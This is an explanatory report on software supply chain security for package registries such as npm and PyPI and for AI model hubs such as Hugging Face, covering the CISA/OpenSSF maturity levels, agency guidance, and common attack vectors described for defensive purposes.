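# Security baselines for software package registries and AI model hubs

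## What registries and model hubs do, and how they are attacked

A package registry stores and indexes software packages for others to download. npm does this for JavaScript, and PyPI, the Python Package Index, does it for Python. A model hub does much the same for trained AI models. On Hugging Face, the best-known hub, users publish and download models, usually with their configuration and code. Both kinds of platform let strangers publish files that other people's machines download and run, often without anyone checking the files first. Security agencies and industry groups have therefore begun to set out what these platforms should do, most notably in the maturity levels that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in 2024.

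Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) puts 2025 downloads from four big registries at 9.8 trillion, or roughly 310,000 per second.

| Registry | Language or platform | Packages, end of 2025 | Downloads in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | 5.59 million | 7.97 trillion |
| Maven Central | Java | 809,000 | 839 billion |
| PyPI | Python | 821,000 | 805 billion |
| NuGet | .NET | 760,000 | 223 billion |

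Machines make most of the downloads, often fetching the same files repeatedly. On Maven Central, the three largest cloud providers account for 86% of the traffic, so a download count is a poor guide to how many people use a package. The catalogues also keep growing. By 30 October 2026, PyPI's front page showed 928,990 projects and 1.1 million user accounts. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and the company's *Hub documentation* now puts the number of models at over 3 million.

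### The path of a package

Suppose a developer named Ines has written a small JavaScript library that works out the time of high tide in a given harbour. She wants to publish it on npm as tidewise, an invented name.

She first opens an account, which makes her the package's maintainer, a person whose account may publish new versions. She sets up a password and multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, often a six-digit code from a phone app. An attacker can use a fake login page to collect this code and relay it to the real site before it expires. Security specialists therefore prefer phishing-resistant MFA, such as a hardware key that uses the WebAuthn standard and works only on the genuine site.

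Ines does not want to log in by hand for every release. She creates an API token, a secret string that lets a program publish on her behalf, and stores it in a CI workflow. CI stands for continuous integration, and the workflow is an automated job on a build service that tests the library, builds it and sends it to the registry. The arrangement is convenient and a little alarming, since anyone who copies the string may be able to publish as Ines. (A newer method, trusted publishing, does away with the stored token: the registry gives a short-lived credential to a workflow that the maintainer has named in advance.)

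The workflow then uploads an archive with a name and a version number, such as 1.0.0, and no one at npm reads it before it is published. *Categorizing package registries* (2025) places npm and PyPI among the unreviewed registries, where a package goes live within seconds of the publish command. Debian, the Linux distribution, has people review packages before they appear. But review can mean little more than checks on packaging and policy, and very few projects read source code systematically.

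The registry adds the release to its index, with a list of the other packages it needs and a hash of the file. A hash is a short value that a program computes from the file's contents, and changing a single byte produces a different hash. Users can therefore check that the file they received matches the one in the index. The hash doesn't show who made the file, so checking that requires a signature. The signer computes the signature from the file with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Someone who steals the private key can also make valid signatures.

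Tom, at the other end, is building a ferry timetable and types a command to install tidewise. His client, the program that fetches packages from the registry, looks up tidewise, works out which other packages it needs and downloads them all. Tom chose one package, but he now trusts the maintainers of every package downloaded. The number can be surprisingly large. In an example from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), installing the popular web framework express brings in about 27 direct dependencies and 68 packages in total.

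The client writes the exact versions into a lockfile. Holding a dependency to one exact version is called version pinning. Pinning to a hash is stricter, because the check also fails if someone swaps the file but keeps the version number. Tom's employer may also keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of all the components in a product. Pinning keeps new releases out until Tom decides to take them, and the SBOM shows his employer which products contain tidewise if something goes wrong with it, but neither stops a bad release by itself.

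The code may then run earlier than Tom expects. Some packages carry an install script, which the client executes during installation (npm version 12 turns these scripts off by default). Other code runs when Tom's program imports the library, with the same access to files and passwords as Tom's own code. ENISA distinguishes installed code from reachable code. For example, an application that uses two functions of express never executes most of it. This limits the risk from accidental bugs, but it helps much less against malicious code, because attackers choose where to put it and will naturally choose a place that runs.

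### The path of a model

Ines has also trained a model that predicts storm surges, and she publishes it on Hugging Face. As before, she creates an account and then an access token for her scripts. To upload the model, however, she creates a repository named inesk/harbour-surge, following the hub's Author/ModelName pattern. The repository is a folder tracked by the version-control system Git. She adds the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration file that describes the model's structure, a documentation page and, if the structure is unusual, some Python code to build it.

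The folder need not have releases in npm's sense. Each change to it is a commit with its own identifier, and Tom can pin that identifier if he thinks to. Otherwise, he gets whatever is on the main branch the day he downloads.

Hugging Face automatically scans the files it hosts. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a virus scanner that checks every upload, a further scan of pickle files, a search for leaked credentials and model scanners from two outside companies. Tom's program then calls one function with the model's name, and a library downloads the files and rebuilds the model in memory. Some file formats hold only weights, so Tom's software must already have the model's structure from somewhere else. Others restore the complete model in a single call, including pickle, Python's general object format, which can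 run code while the file loads. Tom knew he was installing a program when he installed tidewise, but he probably thinks of a model as data.

Other hubs work differently enough that a single set of rules fits them badly. Digregorio and colleagues report that Kaggle publishes nothing about scanning users' models for malware and relies mainly on standard formats and the isolation of its cloud notebooks. PyTorch Hub loads models from GitHub repositories, using a script it finds there, and receives no uploads itself, so a requirement to scan every upload would not apply to it. Some rules also don't fit every package registry. *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024), which sets out the CISA and OpenSSF levels, gives the example of Go's module proxy, which has no user accounts and so needs no policy for recovering them.

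### Where attacks come in

*ORCA* (2025) reports that an inventory of these attacks by Ladisa and colleagues lists 107 vectors. To judge a platform's defences, it is enough to sort the attacks by the step they target, because each defence also applies at a particular step.

The most direct attack is to take over Ines's account. An attacker who phishes her login, or finds her token in a file she published by accident, can release tidewise 1.0.1 under her name, and clients that accept newer versions will install it. On a model hub, stolen credentials let the attacker change files in a repository that people already load from.

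An attacker can exploit a maintainer's build workflow without needing a password. GitHub (2026), the company that runs npm, describes a common flaw in which a workflow starts automatically when an outsider proposes a change, and then executes the outsider's code. The attacker can then try to steal the credentials used to publish releases, in some cases by tampering with stored files that a more privileged workflow later reuses.

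Attacks on names are easier because the attacker doesn't need access to anything Ines controls. In typosquatting, the attacker publishes a package under a name that resembles a known one, such as tidewize, and waits for someone to install it by mistake. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's private one and a higher version number, which causes the client to fetch the public copy. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes a more recent variant, in which attackers register package names that language models frequently make up when they write code. Attackers can also reuse abandoned names. If Ines deletes her Hugging Face account, somebody else can register it, recreate inesk/harbour-surge and serve new files to every program that still uses the old name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this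 model namespace reuse.

A file that runs code is usually the second step in one of these attacks. The attacker first uses a stolen account or a misleading name to get the file onto a developer's machine, where an install script or pickle file then runs the harmful code. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) singles out install scripts because they run immediately, before a developer can inspect the package.

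Last, someone may break into the platform itself. An attacker who can write to the registry's storage and index can replace any file along with its hash, and Ines can't prevent this by protecting her login. A signature can help if the intruder can't reach the signing key and Tom's client checks the signature. Less is written about this case than its seriousness warrants. ENISA's advisory leaves it out, and so does *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), which also puts the takeover of maintainers' accounts under the same heading. It is better to treat the two separately, because a maintainer can do something about a stolen account.

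Real attacks combine these steps. GitHub describes attackers who gain access to one project, collect the credentials they find there and use them to publish malware through other projects, where they collect more credentials. For this reason, GitHub says no single security measure will stop these attacks.

### Asking, offering and requiring

A baseline sets a minimum for a class of platform. A best-practice guide gives advice without setting a minimum, and a binding rule is one that somebody can enforce, whether through a law, a contract or a platform's own terms. Some documents fit more than one category. Cable and Steindler present their levels as best practices to strive for, but also write that every package ecosystem should be working towards at least level 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, so level 1 reads like a baseline even though it is only a suggestion. ENISA's advisory is clearly a guide.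 It addresses developers who install packages, does not cover secure publishing, and carries a legal notice that it is for information only.

Whether a security measure is mandatory also depends on who is being asked to adopt it. A registry may be under no obligation to require MFA, but once it does, Ines has to use it because the registry can refuse her upload.

Whether a registry offers a control or requires it matters a great deal. At level 1 of the CISA and OpenSSF scheme, a registry supports MFA. At level 2 it requires MFA for critical packages, and at level 3 for all maintainers. The technology can be the same at every level, with only the rules about who may decline it changing. Even after years of encouragement, most uploads may not use an optional control. According to PyPI (2025), a little over 20% of file uploads in 2025 came through trusted publishing, and 17% included an attestation,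 a signed statement about the file, such as which workflow built it. Some of the other uploads could not have used trusted publishing, because it works only with build services that PyPI supports.

A default control, which is on until someone turns it off, falls between an optional control and a required one. InfoQ (2026) noted that many of GitHub's changes between March and July 2026 were defaults. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits by default until a release has been public for three days before suggesting it, a delay known as a cooldown. By contrast, staged publishing, which holds a new npm release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, is opt-in.

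The best argument for working on the registry is that a typical user's download passes through it, even if that user only types an install command and has never heard of supply chain attacks. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that when self-spreading malware hit npm in 2025, the company removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained the malware's known traces. After that, nobody could install those copies from npm, and users didn't have to update or configure anything. PyPI has also begun to reject badly formed archives at upload, which doesn't break anything for people who install packages. A new default in the client spreads more slowly, because npm 12 protects only the machines that have it. However, a registry can't remove a bad file that is already on a laptop or in a company's private mirror.

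On Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, so a strict login rule for a small group of publishers would cover nearly all downloads. The rule would not stop new look-alikes that have no downloads yet. Catching those requires monitoring every upload, but ITPro's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* reports that many package registries have teams of two or three people and rely on donated computing.

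## The CISA and OpenSSF maturity levels for package repositories

CISA and OpenSSF set out their maturity levels in *Principles for Package Repository Security*, a web document of a few pages with 32 requirements. Jack Cable, then a senior technical adviser at CISA, and Zach Steindler, an engineer at GitHub, wrote it.

### How the document came about

The idea came from OpenSSF's Securing Software Repositories Working Group, a forum for people who run registries. According to OpenSSF, the group had already surveyed maintainers and other well-placed people from 11 package ecosystems about signing, misleading names and server protection. On 20 June 2023, a contributor to OpenSSF's issue tracker opened a request, *Produce whitepaper of recommendations for securing package repositories*, asking the group to condense its material into a guide for registry administrators. In the discussion, one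 participant advised starting from a list of attacks and matching controls to each. Another thought it simpler to assume that an attacker might take over the whole registry. Cable and Steindler instead sorted the measures by function and difficulty, so a registry's level doesn't show which attacks it should be able to stop.

CISA links the Principles to Objective 1.2 of its Open Source Software Security Roadmap, published in September 2023. That objective was to develop security principles for package managers together with the relevant working groups. Cable said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2024) that this was a priority because water utilities, small companies and government agencies all depend on open source software, which most likely reaches them through a registry.

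Steindler posted a draft with 29 requirements in December 2023, and registry maintainers and other readers reviewed it line by line. Version 0.1 was released on 8 February 2024. The same day, Steindler opened a feedback thread for version 0.2 under his GitHub name, steiza (2024), and he was still adding ideas to it in September 2025. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists an update among the group's plans for 2026, but version 0.2 does not appear to be out yet.

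### Which requirements apply to which platform

Registries differ too much for one list to suit them all, so Cable and Steindler first sort them by whether they have user accounts and whether they accept finished packages, build packages for their users or only host source code. For example, npm accepts packages that maintainers have already built, while Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, builds packages itself.

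The answers decide which of four tracks apply. The authentication track, on proving who a user is, covers every registry with accounts. The authorization track, on what a user or program may do once logged in, covers registries that have accounts and accept built packages. Everyone has to consider the other two tracks, on general capabilities and command-line tools.

Go's module proxy has no accounts and hosts only source code, so it can skip the authentication and authorization categories, which contain 18 of the 32 requirements. The exemption is fairly reasonable because, as getcommit.dev's *four ecosystems one vulnerability* explains, Go has no publish command and no registry credential to phish. A maintainer publishes a release by pushing a tag, a named marker for a particular commit, to a Git repository. But an attacker who takes over the maintainer's account at the code host can also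 push a tag, so the risk has moved to code hosts such as GitHub, and the levels do not cover code hosting.

The sorting works less well for crates.io, the Rust registry. It accepts source code, so on a literal reading it can skip the authorization track. But a member of the crates.io team pointed out in steiza's thread that the registry issues publishing tokens with separate permissions and takes part in GitHub's secret scanning, both of which the authorization track covers. Users also log in to crates.io through GitHub, and a reviewer in Steindler's *Add Principles for Package Repository Security*, the drafting thread, asked whether that counts as having user accounts, since crates.io holds no passwords. Version 0.1 does not answer this question. It also has no category for mirrors, which copy another registry's packages and accept no uploads, although a mirror that misses a takedown can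 keep serving malware.

### The requirements, track by track

Each track runs from level 1 (basic) through level 2 (moderate) to level 3 (advanced). Level 0 means very little security maturity and has no requirements.

| Track | Level | Items | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 1 | 5 | Verified email addresses; a written account recovery policy; support for MFA, at least with codes from an app; emails to maintainers about critical account changes; protection against guessing of passwords and second factors |
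| Authentication | 2 | 4 | Detection of abandoned email domains; support for phishing-resistant MFA; compulsory MFA for critical packages; checks for passwords that have leaked elsewhere |
| Authentication | 3 | 3 | Support for login without a password, such as passkeys; compulsory MFA for all maintainers; compulsory phishing-resistant MFA for critical packages |
| Authorization | 1 | 2 | API tokens limited to particular packages; a recognisable prefix on tokens |
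| Authorization | 2 | 1 | Separate roles for managing users and for publishing |
| Authorization | 3 | 3 | Short-lived tokens through OpenID Connect (trusted publishing); scanning for leaked tokens by outside services, with automatic revocation; support for build provenance |
| General capabilities | 1 | 2 | A vulnerability disclosure policy with legal protection for researchers; steps against typosquatting |
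| General capabilities | 2 | 4 | No replacing of published versions and no reuse of a deleted name and version; reporting of suspicious packages by website, client and API; steps to detect malware; warnings on the website about vulnerable dependencies |
| General capabilities | 3 | 3 | Periodic security reviews of the infrastructure; a public log of events; machine-readable advisories about malicious packages |
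| Command-line tools | 1 | 1 | Pinning of dependencies, for example by version or hash |
| Command-line tools | 2 | 1 | Warnings about vulnerable dependencies during installation |
| Command-line tools | 3 | 3 | Production of SBOMs; automatic upgrades away from known vulnerabilities where possible; analysis of whether a program can reach the vulnerable code |

Steindler (2024) explains in *How to Make Programming Language Package Repositories More Secure* that the group arranged the measures by how difficult they are to implement. A level is therefore a better guide to a registry's effort than to its users' protection, and some placements make sense only as a ranking of difficulty.

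For multi-factor authentication (MFA), level 1 requires support for app codes at minimum, and codes sent by text message, email or phone call don't count. The apps are free, but the registry has to store a shared secret for each user, which a thief could copy, whereas with WebAuthn it stores only public keys. Level 2 adds support for WebAuthn or something equally hard to phish. It also makes MFA compulsory for critical packages, which Cable and Steindler suggest defining as the top 1% by downloads. A registry that requires MFA for everyone needs people to help hobbyists who lose their phones, and several reviewers of the draft wanted the requirement to include a support team with a defined recovery process.

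A written account recovery policy is at level 1 because it takes little effort. Cable and Steindler (2024) cite it in their release post, *OpenSSF Securing Software Repositories Working Group Releases Principles for Package Repository Security*, as an example of a simple action that can do a lot of good. One reviewer argued that documentation alone was too little, because attackers can talk support staff into resetting an account, which makes strong MFA useless. The final text still calls only for a documented policy.

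The check for abandoned email domains is at level 2, which is the hardest placement to defend. If a user registers with an address at their own domain and later lets the domain lapse, an attacker could buy it, request a password reset from the registry and receive the email. The suggested defence is to look up the domain's public registration record and block recovery by email if the owner has abandoned the domain. Three reviewers wanted to move the check to level 3 because the records are unreliable and a domain that looks abandoned may only have changed registrar.

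In the authorization track, the easier measures support the harder ones. Restricting a token to one package limits what a thief can do with it. A fixed prefix lets scanning services recognise a leaked token in public code, and at level 3 they report the token to the registry, which revokes it automatically. Trusted publishing and build provenance are also at level 3, and both need cooperation from outside build services. Trusted publishing has since spread, and OpenSSF lists its release on crates.io, npm and NuGet among the highlights of 2025. A measure that counted as advanced in early 2024 can therefore look fairly ordinary two years later, but the scheme has no rule for moving it to a lower level.

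The general track begins with a disclosure policy, which sets out how researchers can report flaws in the registry and protects them legally if they follow it. The registry should try to fix reported flaws within 90 days. It can counter typosquatting by giving each publisher a separate namespace or by looking for similar names. The ban on replacing published versions is at level 2, though one reviewer considered it a core requirement that belonged at level 1. The reviewer has a point, since anyone who pins a dependency by version number alone relies on that ban. Version 0.1 also leaves out another reviewer's proposed level 1 requirement for logs that let maintainers see recent sensitive actions on their own accounts and projects, as PyPI's do. That requirement would have been a useful step towards the public event log at level 3.

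Apart from the disclosure policy, only the periodic review at level 3 deals directly with a break-in at the registry itself. That seems late, given what an intruder could do there. A group of registry users discussed the document at an open source security summit that CISA held in March 2024. They argued that none of the other measures matter if the registry's own build and operating systems are insecure, according to their notes, which Wheeler (2024) published in *Brainstorm ideas on how to improve "Principles for Package Repository Security"*.

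The command-line track raises a different problem because a registry may not control the client. Some languages have several popular clients, and it is unclear which of them should be scored. The last item, on reachable code, also combines two jobs. Someone has to publish which function is vulnerable, and the client then has to work out whether the program calls it. No level requires a client to check signatures. One participant in steiza's thread suggested adding checksums that users can verify by hand at level 1, automatic signature checks at level 2, and checks on individual files, even offline, at level 3.

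### Scoring an invented registry

Stowage is an invented registry for a mid-sized programming language. A non-profit runs it with three paid staff, and it holds 40,000 packages. It has accounts and accepts built packages, so all four tracks apply. Stowage meets 17 of the 32 requirements. To reach a level, a registry must meet every requirement under the table's strict score but can miss one under the lenient score.

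| Track | Level 1 items met | Level 2 items met | Level 3 items met | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Authorization | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| General capabilities | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Command-line tools | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 2 | 2 |

Stowage's zero for authentication looks harsh, since the registry supports security keys and passkeys and requires MFA for its 400 most-downloaded packages. It fails level 1 on the strict reading because its staff recover lost accounts case by case and have never written the policy down. The lenient reading gives an absurd result for authorization, where Stowage reaches level 2 without meeting that level's only requirement, because the rule allows one missed item.

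Cable and Steindler don't say which reading is right. A sentence suggested in Steindler's drafting thread would have settled the question by requiring a registry to meet every item in every applicable track before claiming a level. Version 0.1 includes the surrounding lines, which describe the tracks, but omits that sentence. Under the omitted rule, Stowage would be at level 0 because it lacks a page of text. Averaging the tracks instead gives 1.0 on the strict scores and 1.5 on the lenient ones.

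Outsiders who score registries have had to invent their own rules. *Open Source Package Ecosystem* (2025), an unofficial survey, scores five registries on the four tracks and averages the results to one decimal place, without explaining how it arrived at the track scores. It attributes Maven Central's top score for command-line tools to a requirement that publishers sign packages with GPG, an encryption program, but that track doesn't cover signing.

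Several individual answers for Stowage are also debatable. It refuses a new name that differs from an existing one only by a hyphen. This counts as a pass because it prevents some typosquatting, but tidewize would still get through. Users can report a suspicious package on the website but not through the client or the API, which counts as a failure in the table because the requirement includes all three. Counting it as a pass would raise the lenient score for general capabilities to 2. Stowage also paid for one security review three years ago. It is unclear whether one review amounts to a periodic programme, and the table counts it as a failure.

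For now, Stowage's own staff would make these judgements. The release post describes the framework as a tool for self-assessment and names no assessor or evidence that a registry must produce. According to Wheeler's thread, a participant at the summit asked how third parties could verify the results. They could check some results by opening an account and looking for the option to add a security key. They would find it much harder to tell whether a registry blocks repeated password guesses, and they could not check a review that was never published.

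A list of gaps is more useful to Stowage than the score. The table below lists all 15 gaps in rough order of cost. The dollar figures come from *Open Source Package Ecosystem*, and the other estimates are guesses of the kind Stowage's staff would have to make themselves.

| Likely cost | Gaps (level in brackets) |
|---|---|
| Days or weeks of staff time | Written recovery policy (1); check for leaked passwords (2); reporting through client and API (2); scanning for known malware (2); leaked-token scanning and revocation (3) |
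| Weeks or months of programming | Publishing roles (2); check for abandoned domains (2); public event log (3); SBOM production (3); automatic upgrades (3) |
| Modest programming, then continuing support work | Phishing-resistant MFA for critical packages (3); MFA for all maintainers (3) |
| Large projects or outside contracts | Periodic security reviews, at $50,000 to $300,000 each (3); build provenance, at $100,000 to $500,000 (3); analysis of reachable code (3) |

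Items at higher levels don't always cost more. Leaked-token scanning is a level 3 item, but Stowage can add it fairly cheaply because its tokens already have a prefix. Malware detection is at level 2, and a registry can satisfy the wording cheaply by comparing uploads with known malicious code. *Open Source Package Ecosystem* puts round-the-clock detection with machine learning at $500,000 to $2 million a year, but it would earn a registry no extra credit. With three staff, Stowage would do best to write its recovery policy this week and then work through the cheap items, whatever their level.

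### Why the scheme is voluntary, and what its critics want

On the podcast, Steindler called the document "a menu that you can order off of and not a mandate". The working group couldn't issue a mandate anyway, because its remit, as OpenSSF describes it, rules out binding obligations on members. Steindler also argued that each ecosystem's history makes some changes easy and others hard. Many ecosystems also have a formal process in which the community debates a proposal before anyone builds it. Steindler warned that a registry can't simply copy another's implementation, though it can learn from the other's design and mistakes.

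The other reason is funding. Non-profits run many of the registries, and Cable and Steindler wanted to give them something to put in a grant application. A registry can find a gap in its security, write a proposal to close it and show a funder that CISA and OpenSSF consider the work worthwhile. Registries already relied on grants. Steindler recounts that PyPI had paid for its MFA and API tokens several years earlier with money from the Open Technology Fund. Applying separately for each feature is a lot of work, so more recent requests have tended to ask for a salaried security specialist instead, and that person needs a plan to work from. An aspirational top level suits this purpose. Cable and Steindler call level 3 aspirational "especially for smaller package management ecosystems", and when a reviewer asked what smaller meant, someone replied that it depended on the resources a registry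 has for building these features.

However, a registry may have a plan but lack the resources to carry it out. The registry users in Wheeler's notes thought that CRAN, which distributes packages for the statistics language R, would probably like to meet many of the requirements but had no resources to do so. They added that most registries have fewer than ten staff, though a major infrastructure service often needs that many.

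The sharpest dispute in the drafting thread was over compulsory MFA for all maintainers. One reviewer objected that hardware keys cost money and that a blanket rule would burden hobbyists for the benefit of companies and governments. The reviewer also feared that the requirements would escalate from app codes to expensive approved keys and, some years later, a national ID. The reviewer preferred that the registry publish a security profile for each package, so that demanding customers could choose packages whose maintainers all use MFA.

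Steindler replied that app codes would satisfy the requirement, and that GitHub's MFA programme had substantially reduced account takeovers while remaining accessible worldwide. This addresses the objection about cost, but not the concern that requirements would keep tightening. Level 3 already requires phishing-resistant MFA for critical packages, though it asks the registry to supply the keys if possible. Another participant argued that public profiles would show attackers which packages lack MFA. The objector thought this risk was tiny and said that onerous publishing rules might push casual authors to distribute code directly from Git, outside the registry's checks, though nobody in the thread had data on that.

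Profiles also have a practical weakness. Tom chose one package but got its dependencies too, so he would need to check the profile of every dependency, or have a client that did it for him. Even so, participants at a February 2026 meeting of registry operators wanted subtler ways to signal how secure a package is, according to OpenSSF's account of the meeting, *Advancing Package Repository Security Through Collaboration* (2026). They recognised that not all projects can or should meet the same requirements at the same time.

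Some registry maintainers doubted that the levels should be numbered. When they scored their own registries at the summit, they often got results such as mostly level 1 with one item from level 3, or level 2 with one item missing from level 1. One of them suggested using colours or a checklist instead. Steindler had conceded much of this when he closed the drafting thread, writing that the feedback showed there was no single linear path for everyone. Given that, the numbers seem to add only a score that funders and the press can quote.

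Critics also disagreed about the level of detail. The users in Wheeler's notes found the requirements too specific and wanted each to start from a goal, with the measures as examples. Another summit participant found them too vague and asked what would count as a defence against typosquatting. Stating the goals could help with both complaints, because a registry that knew what a measure was meant to achieve could judge for itself whether its hyphen rule was good enough.

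The framework doesn't mention dependency confusion by name. It requires clients to support pinning but leaves out a reviewer's request that they also be able to pin the source registry. The summit notes also mention resilience, because many registries depend on a single company, Fastly, to deliver their files, sometimes on one-year contracts.

Some gaps may be deliberate. The draft rules for version 0.2 would admit a measure only if at least one ecosystem had deployed it successfully, and would exclude anything already widespread, such as HTTPS encryption. A reviewer who had spent years removing unencrypted downloads from the Java ecosystem objected that new servers might still get this wrong. The exclusion is reasonable for a roadmap but a poor rule for a baseline, because a new registry could reach level 1 while serving its packages over an unencrypted connection.

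## What other agency guidance, standards and laws ask, and of whom

Cable and Steindler wrote their Principles for people who run registries. Most other official documents address people who download packages and models or build products from them. The main exception is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which can bind a platform, though rarely just for hosting other people's files.

### ENISA's advice to developers

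ENISA published version 1.1 of its advisory on package managers in March 2026, after a call for feedback that drew 15 contributions. The advisory divides a developer's work with packages into four stages: selecting a package, integrating it, monitoring it and dealing with any flaws found in it.

ENISA advises developers to ask whether they need a package at all before they look into its reputation. If they do need it, they should use an official registry, search the vulnerability databases and prefer packages with provenance, a record of the source and build process that produced a file. When installing, they should enforce hashes and limit their client to approved registries, perhaps through a local proxy that keeps its own copies. npm's client automatically checks files against the hashes in the lockfile, but developers using Python's pip may need to switch that check on. ENISA also gives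 an optional command that avoids brand-new releases by installing packages as they stood seven days earlier.

ENISA warns that pinning can leave a known flaw in place for longer if nobody reviews the updates. It also warns that turning off install scripts can break packages, so it thinks this measure may suit high-security environments better.

Some of the advice depends on what the registry provides. Tom can't prefer packages with provenance if the registry doesn't publish any. The advisory's scope excludes what registries themselves should do. Nesbitt, who blogs about package management, objects that ENISA takes registries as a given and never discusses what makes one trustworthy, such as its governance or how it assigns names. To avoid typosquatting, ENISA advises verifying names carefully. Nesbitt calls that fine but reactive, and considers detection by the registry more scalable. Nesbitt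 also notes that ENISA leaves out GitHub Actions, a build service that now matters to the security of PyPI and npm because of trusted publishing.

ENISA's advisory has a short part on AI, which covers coding assistants that choose packages for a developer. ENISA recommends keeping track of the packages they choose and reviewing whether the project needs them. The advisory does not cover obtaining AI models.

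### CISA's guide for federal agencies

In July 2026, CISA published *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices* for US federal agencies. According to ExecutiveGov, Executive Orders 14144 and 14306 are behind it. CISA recommends that agencies assess open source software before adopting it, keep an inventory of components and apply patches as soon as practical, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*. *Open source code just as secure as proprietary software* describes CISA's checklist, the C4 framework, which covers codebase, community, conduct and configuration. All four concern the project rather than the registry that delivers its files. For example, an agency would look at how recently someone updated the code and whether the project has a process for disclosing vulnerabilities.

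CISA wants agencies to approach "open source" AI systems differently. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* quotes its reason, which is that the licences don't require enough transparency for anyone to evaluate the software. A company can release a model under an open licence but keep the training data private, so an agency may not be able to establish where the model came from or whether someone manipulated its development. In that case, CISA recommends treating the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and managing the risk more strictly, Help Net Security reports.

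This test is demanding, and a download page can't show whether a model passes it. Suppose a federal agency wants to use harbour-surge, the storm surge model that Ines published. Even if she signed every file, the hub scanned them all and the agency confirmed that each hash matched, the model would fail if Ines had not disclosed her training data. A hub could help by requiring publishers to describe their data, but CISA leaves the question to the agency. None of these press accounts reports any advice on choosing a hub, on file formats or on checking a model's hashes and signatures.

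CISA encourages agencies to implement the guide but does not require them to. In May 2026, CISA and the G7 released minimum elements for an SBOM that covers AI systems. ABA Banking Journal's *CISA, G7 release guidance for AI software ‘ingredients list’* (2026) reports that these elements are also not mandatory and that CISA expects the list to grow.

### The joint guidance on AI supply chains

The most specific advice on downloading models comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, which published the first edition on 16 October 2025. In March 2026, it reissued the guidance with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, and with the US National Security Agency. The agencies wrote it for organisations that develop or deploy AI, which can also use it to draw up questions for their vendors.

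The first edition warned that pre-trained open-source models from public websites can make supply chain risks "more pronounced". The reissue, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, says more mildly that pre-trained models are beneficial but can bring existing compromises with them. Both editions recommend trusted and reputable providers, say that this doesn't eliminate the risk, and advise readers to treat everything from the web as untrusted. The reissue adds a preference for models whose documentation lists training data sources and known limitations. The agencies don't explain how to recognise a reputable provider. On Hugging Face, "provider" could mean the hub or the account that uploaded the model, and those may deserve very different amounts of trust.

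The agencies' advice on file formats is firmer. They recommend formats that hold only weights and can't execute code, such as safetensors, or immutable graph formats, along with loading options that accept only weights. They say these methods rarely have significant downsides compared with conventional ones, so organisations should use them where possible. This advice is for whoever saves or loads the file, and it includes no request for hubs to refuse the riskier formats.

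The agencies recommend checksums, hashes and digital signatures for verification. In the part about data, they caution that such a check compares a file with its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. If the hash matches, Tom has the file Ines uploaded, but it would also match if someone had poisoned the model on her laptop before she uploaded it. The agencies therefore also recommend testing a model's behaviour and keeping a "model registry", meaning an organisation's own list of approved versions, not a public hub.

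The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the changes, lists a new section on quarantine, under which organisations should hold outside data on isolated systems and test it before letting it in. The section covers only data, but quarantine would make at least as much sense for model files, because some of them run code when a program loads them.

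The first edition described scanners for malware hidden inside models as effective against certain types. The reissue drops that assessment, though the change doesn't stand out in the summary, and advises users to judge the tools for themselves before relying on them. Both editions cite 2025 research in which malicious model files kept reaching popular sharing platforms undetected by the platforms' checks, but the agencies draw no recommendation for the platforms from it.

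### Standards for AI developers and for projects

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, later turned the code into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which is also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Both place most duties on developers, who create or adapt models, and on system operators, who put them into use.

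Several clauses are relevant to downloaded models. Developers and operators should secure their supply chains and rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. An operator who picks a poorly documented model should be able to justify that choice in writing. Developers who share model components should release cryptographic hashes so recipients can check what they received.

The UK government left out vendors that only offer or sell other people's models, which seems to include a hub that only hosts them. The same hub would count as a developer if it published its own model or fine-tuned someone else's, and as an operator if it ran one for customers.

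The US standards agency NIST gives similar advice in SP 800-218A, a 2024 supplement to its framework for secure software development. The supplement is for organisations that produce AI models, build systems with them or acquire those systems. It recommends that producers supply hashes or signatures for a model and its components, and that anyone reusing a model first verify its integrity and provenance and scan it for malicious content. The guidance is also voluntary, and it assigns no tasks specifically to hubs. Hubs still affect how easy it is to follow, because producers need somewhere to publish signatures and users need a client that checks them.

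OpenSSF's Open Source Project Security (OSPS) Baseline is for individual projects. It is easy to confuse with the registry levels because OpenSSF backs both and both run up to level 3. An early draft, *Open Source Project Security Baseline*, includes at level 2 a guide for contributors and a machine-readable list of dependencies with every release. OpenSSF reports that more than 150 hours of community work helped one project, Kubescape, reach level 2 and harden at least a dozen code repositories. A project at that level can still publish through a registry at level 0, where its account may be fairly easy to take over.

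### Hosting under the Cyber Resilience Act

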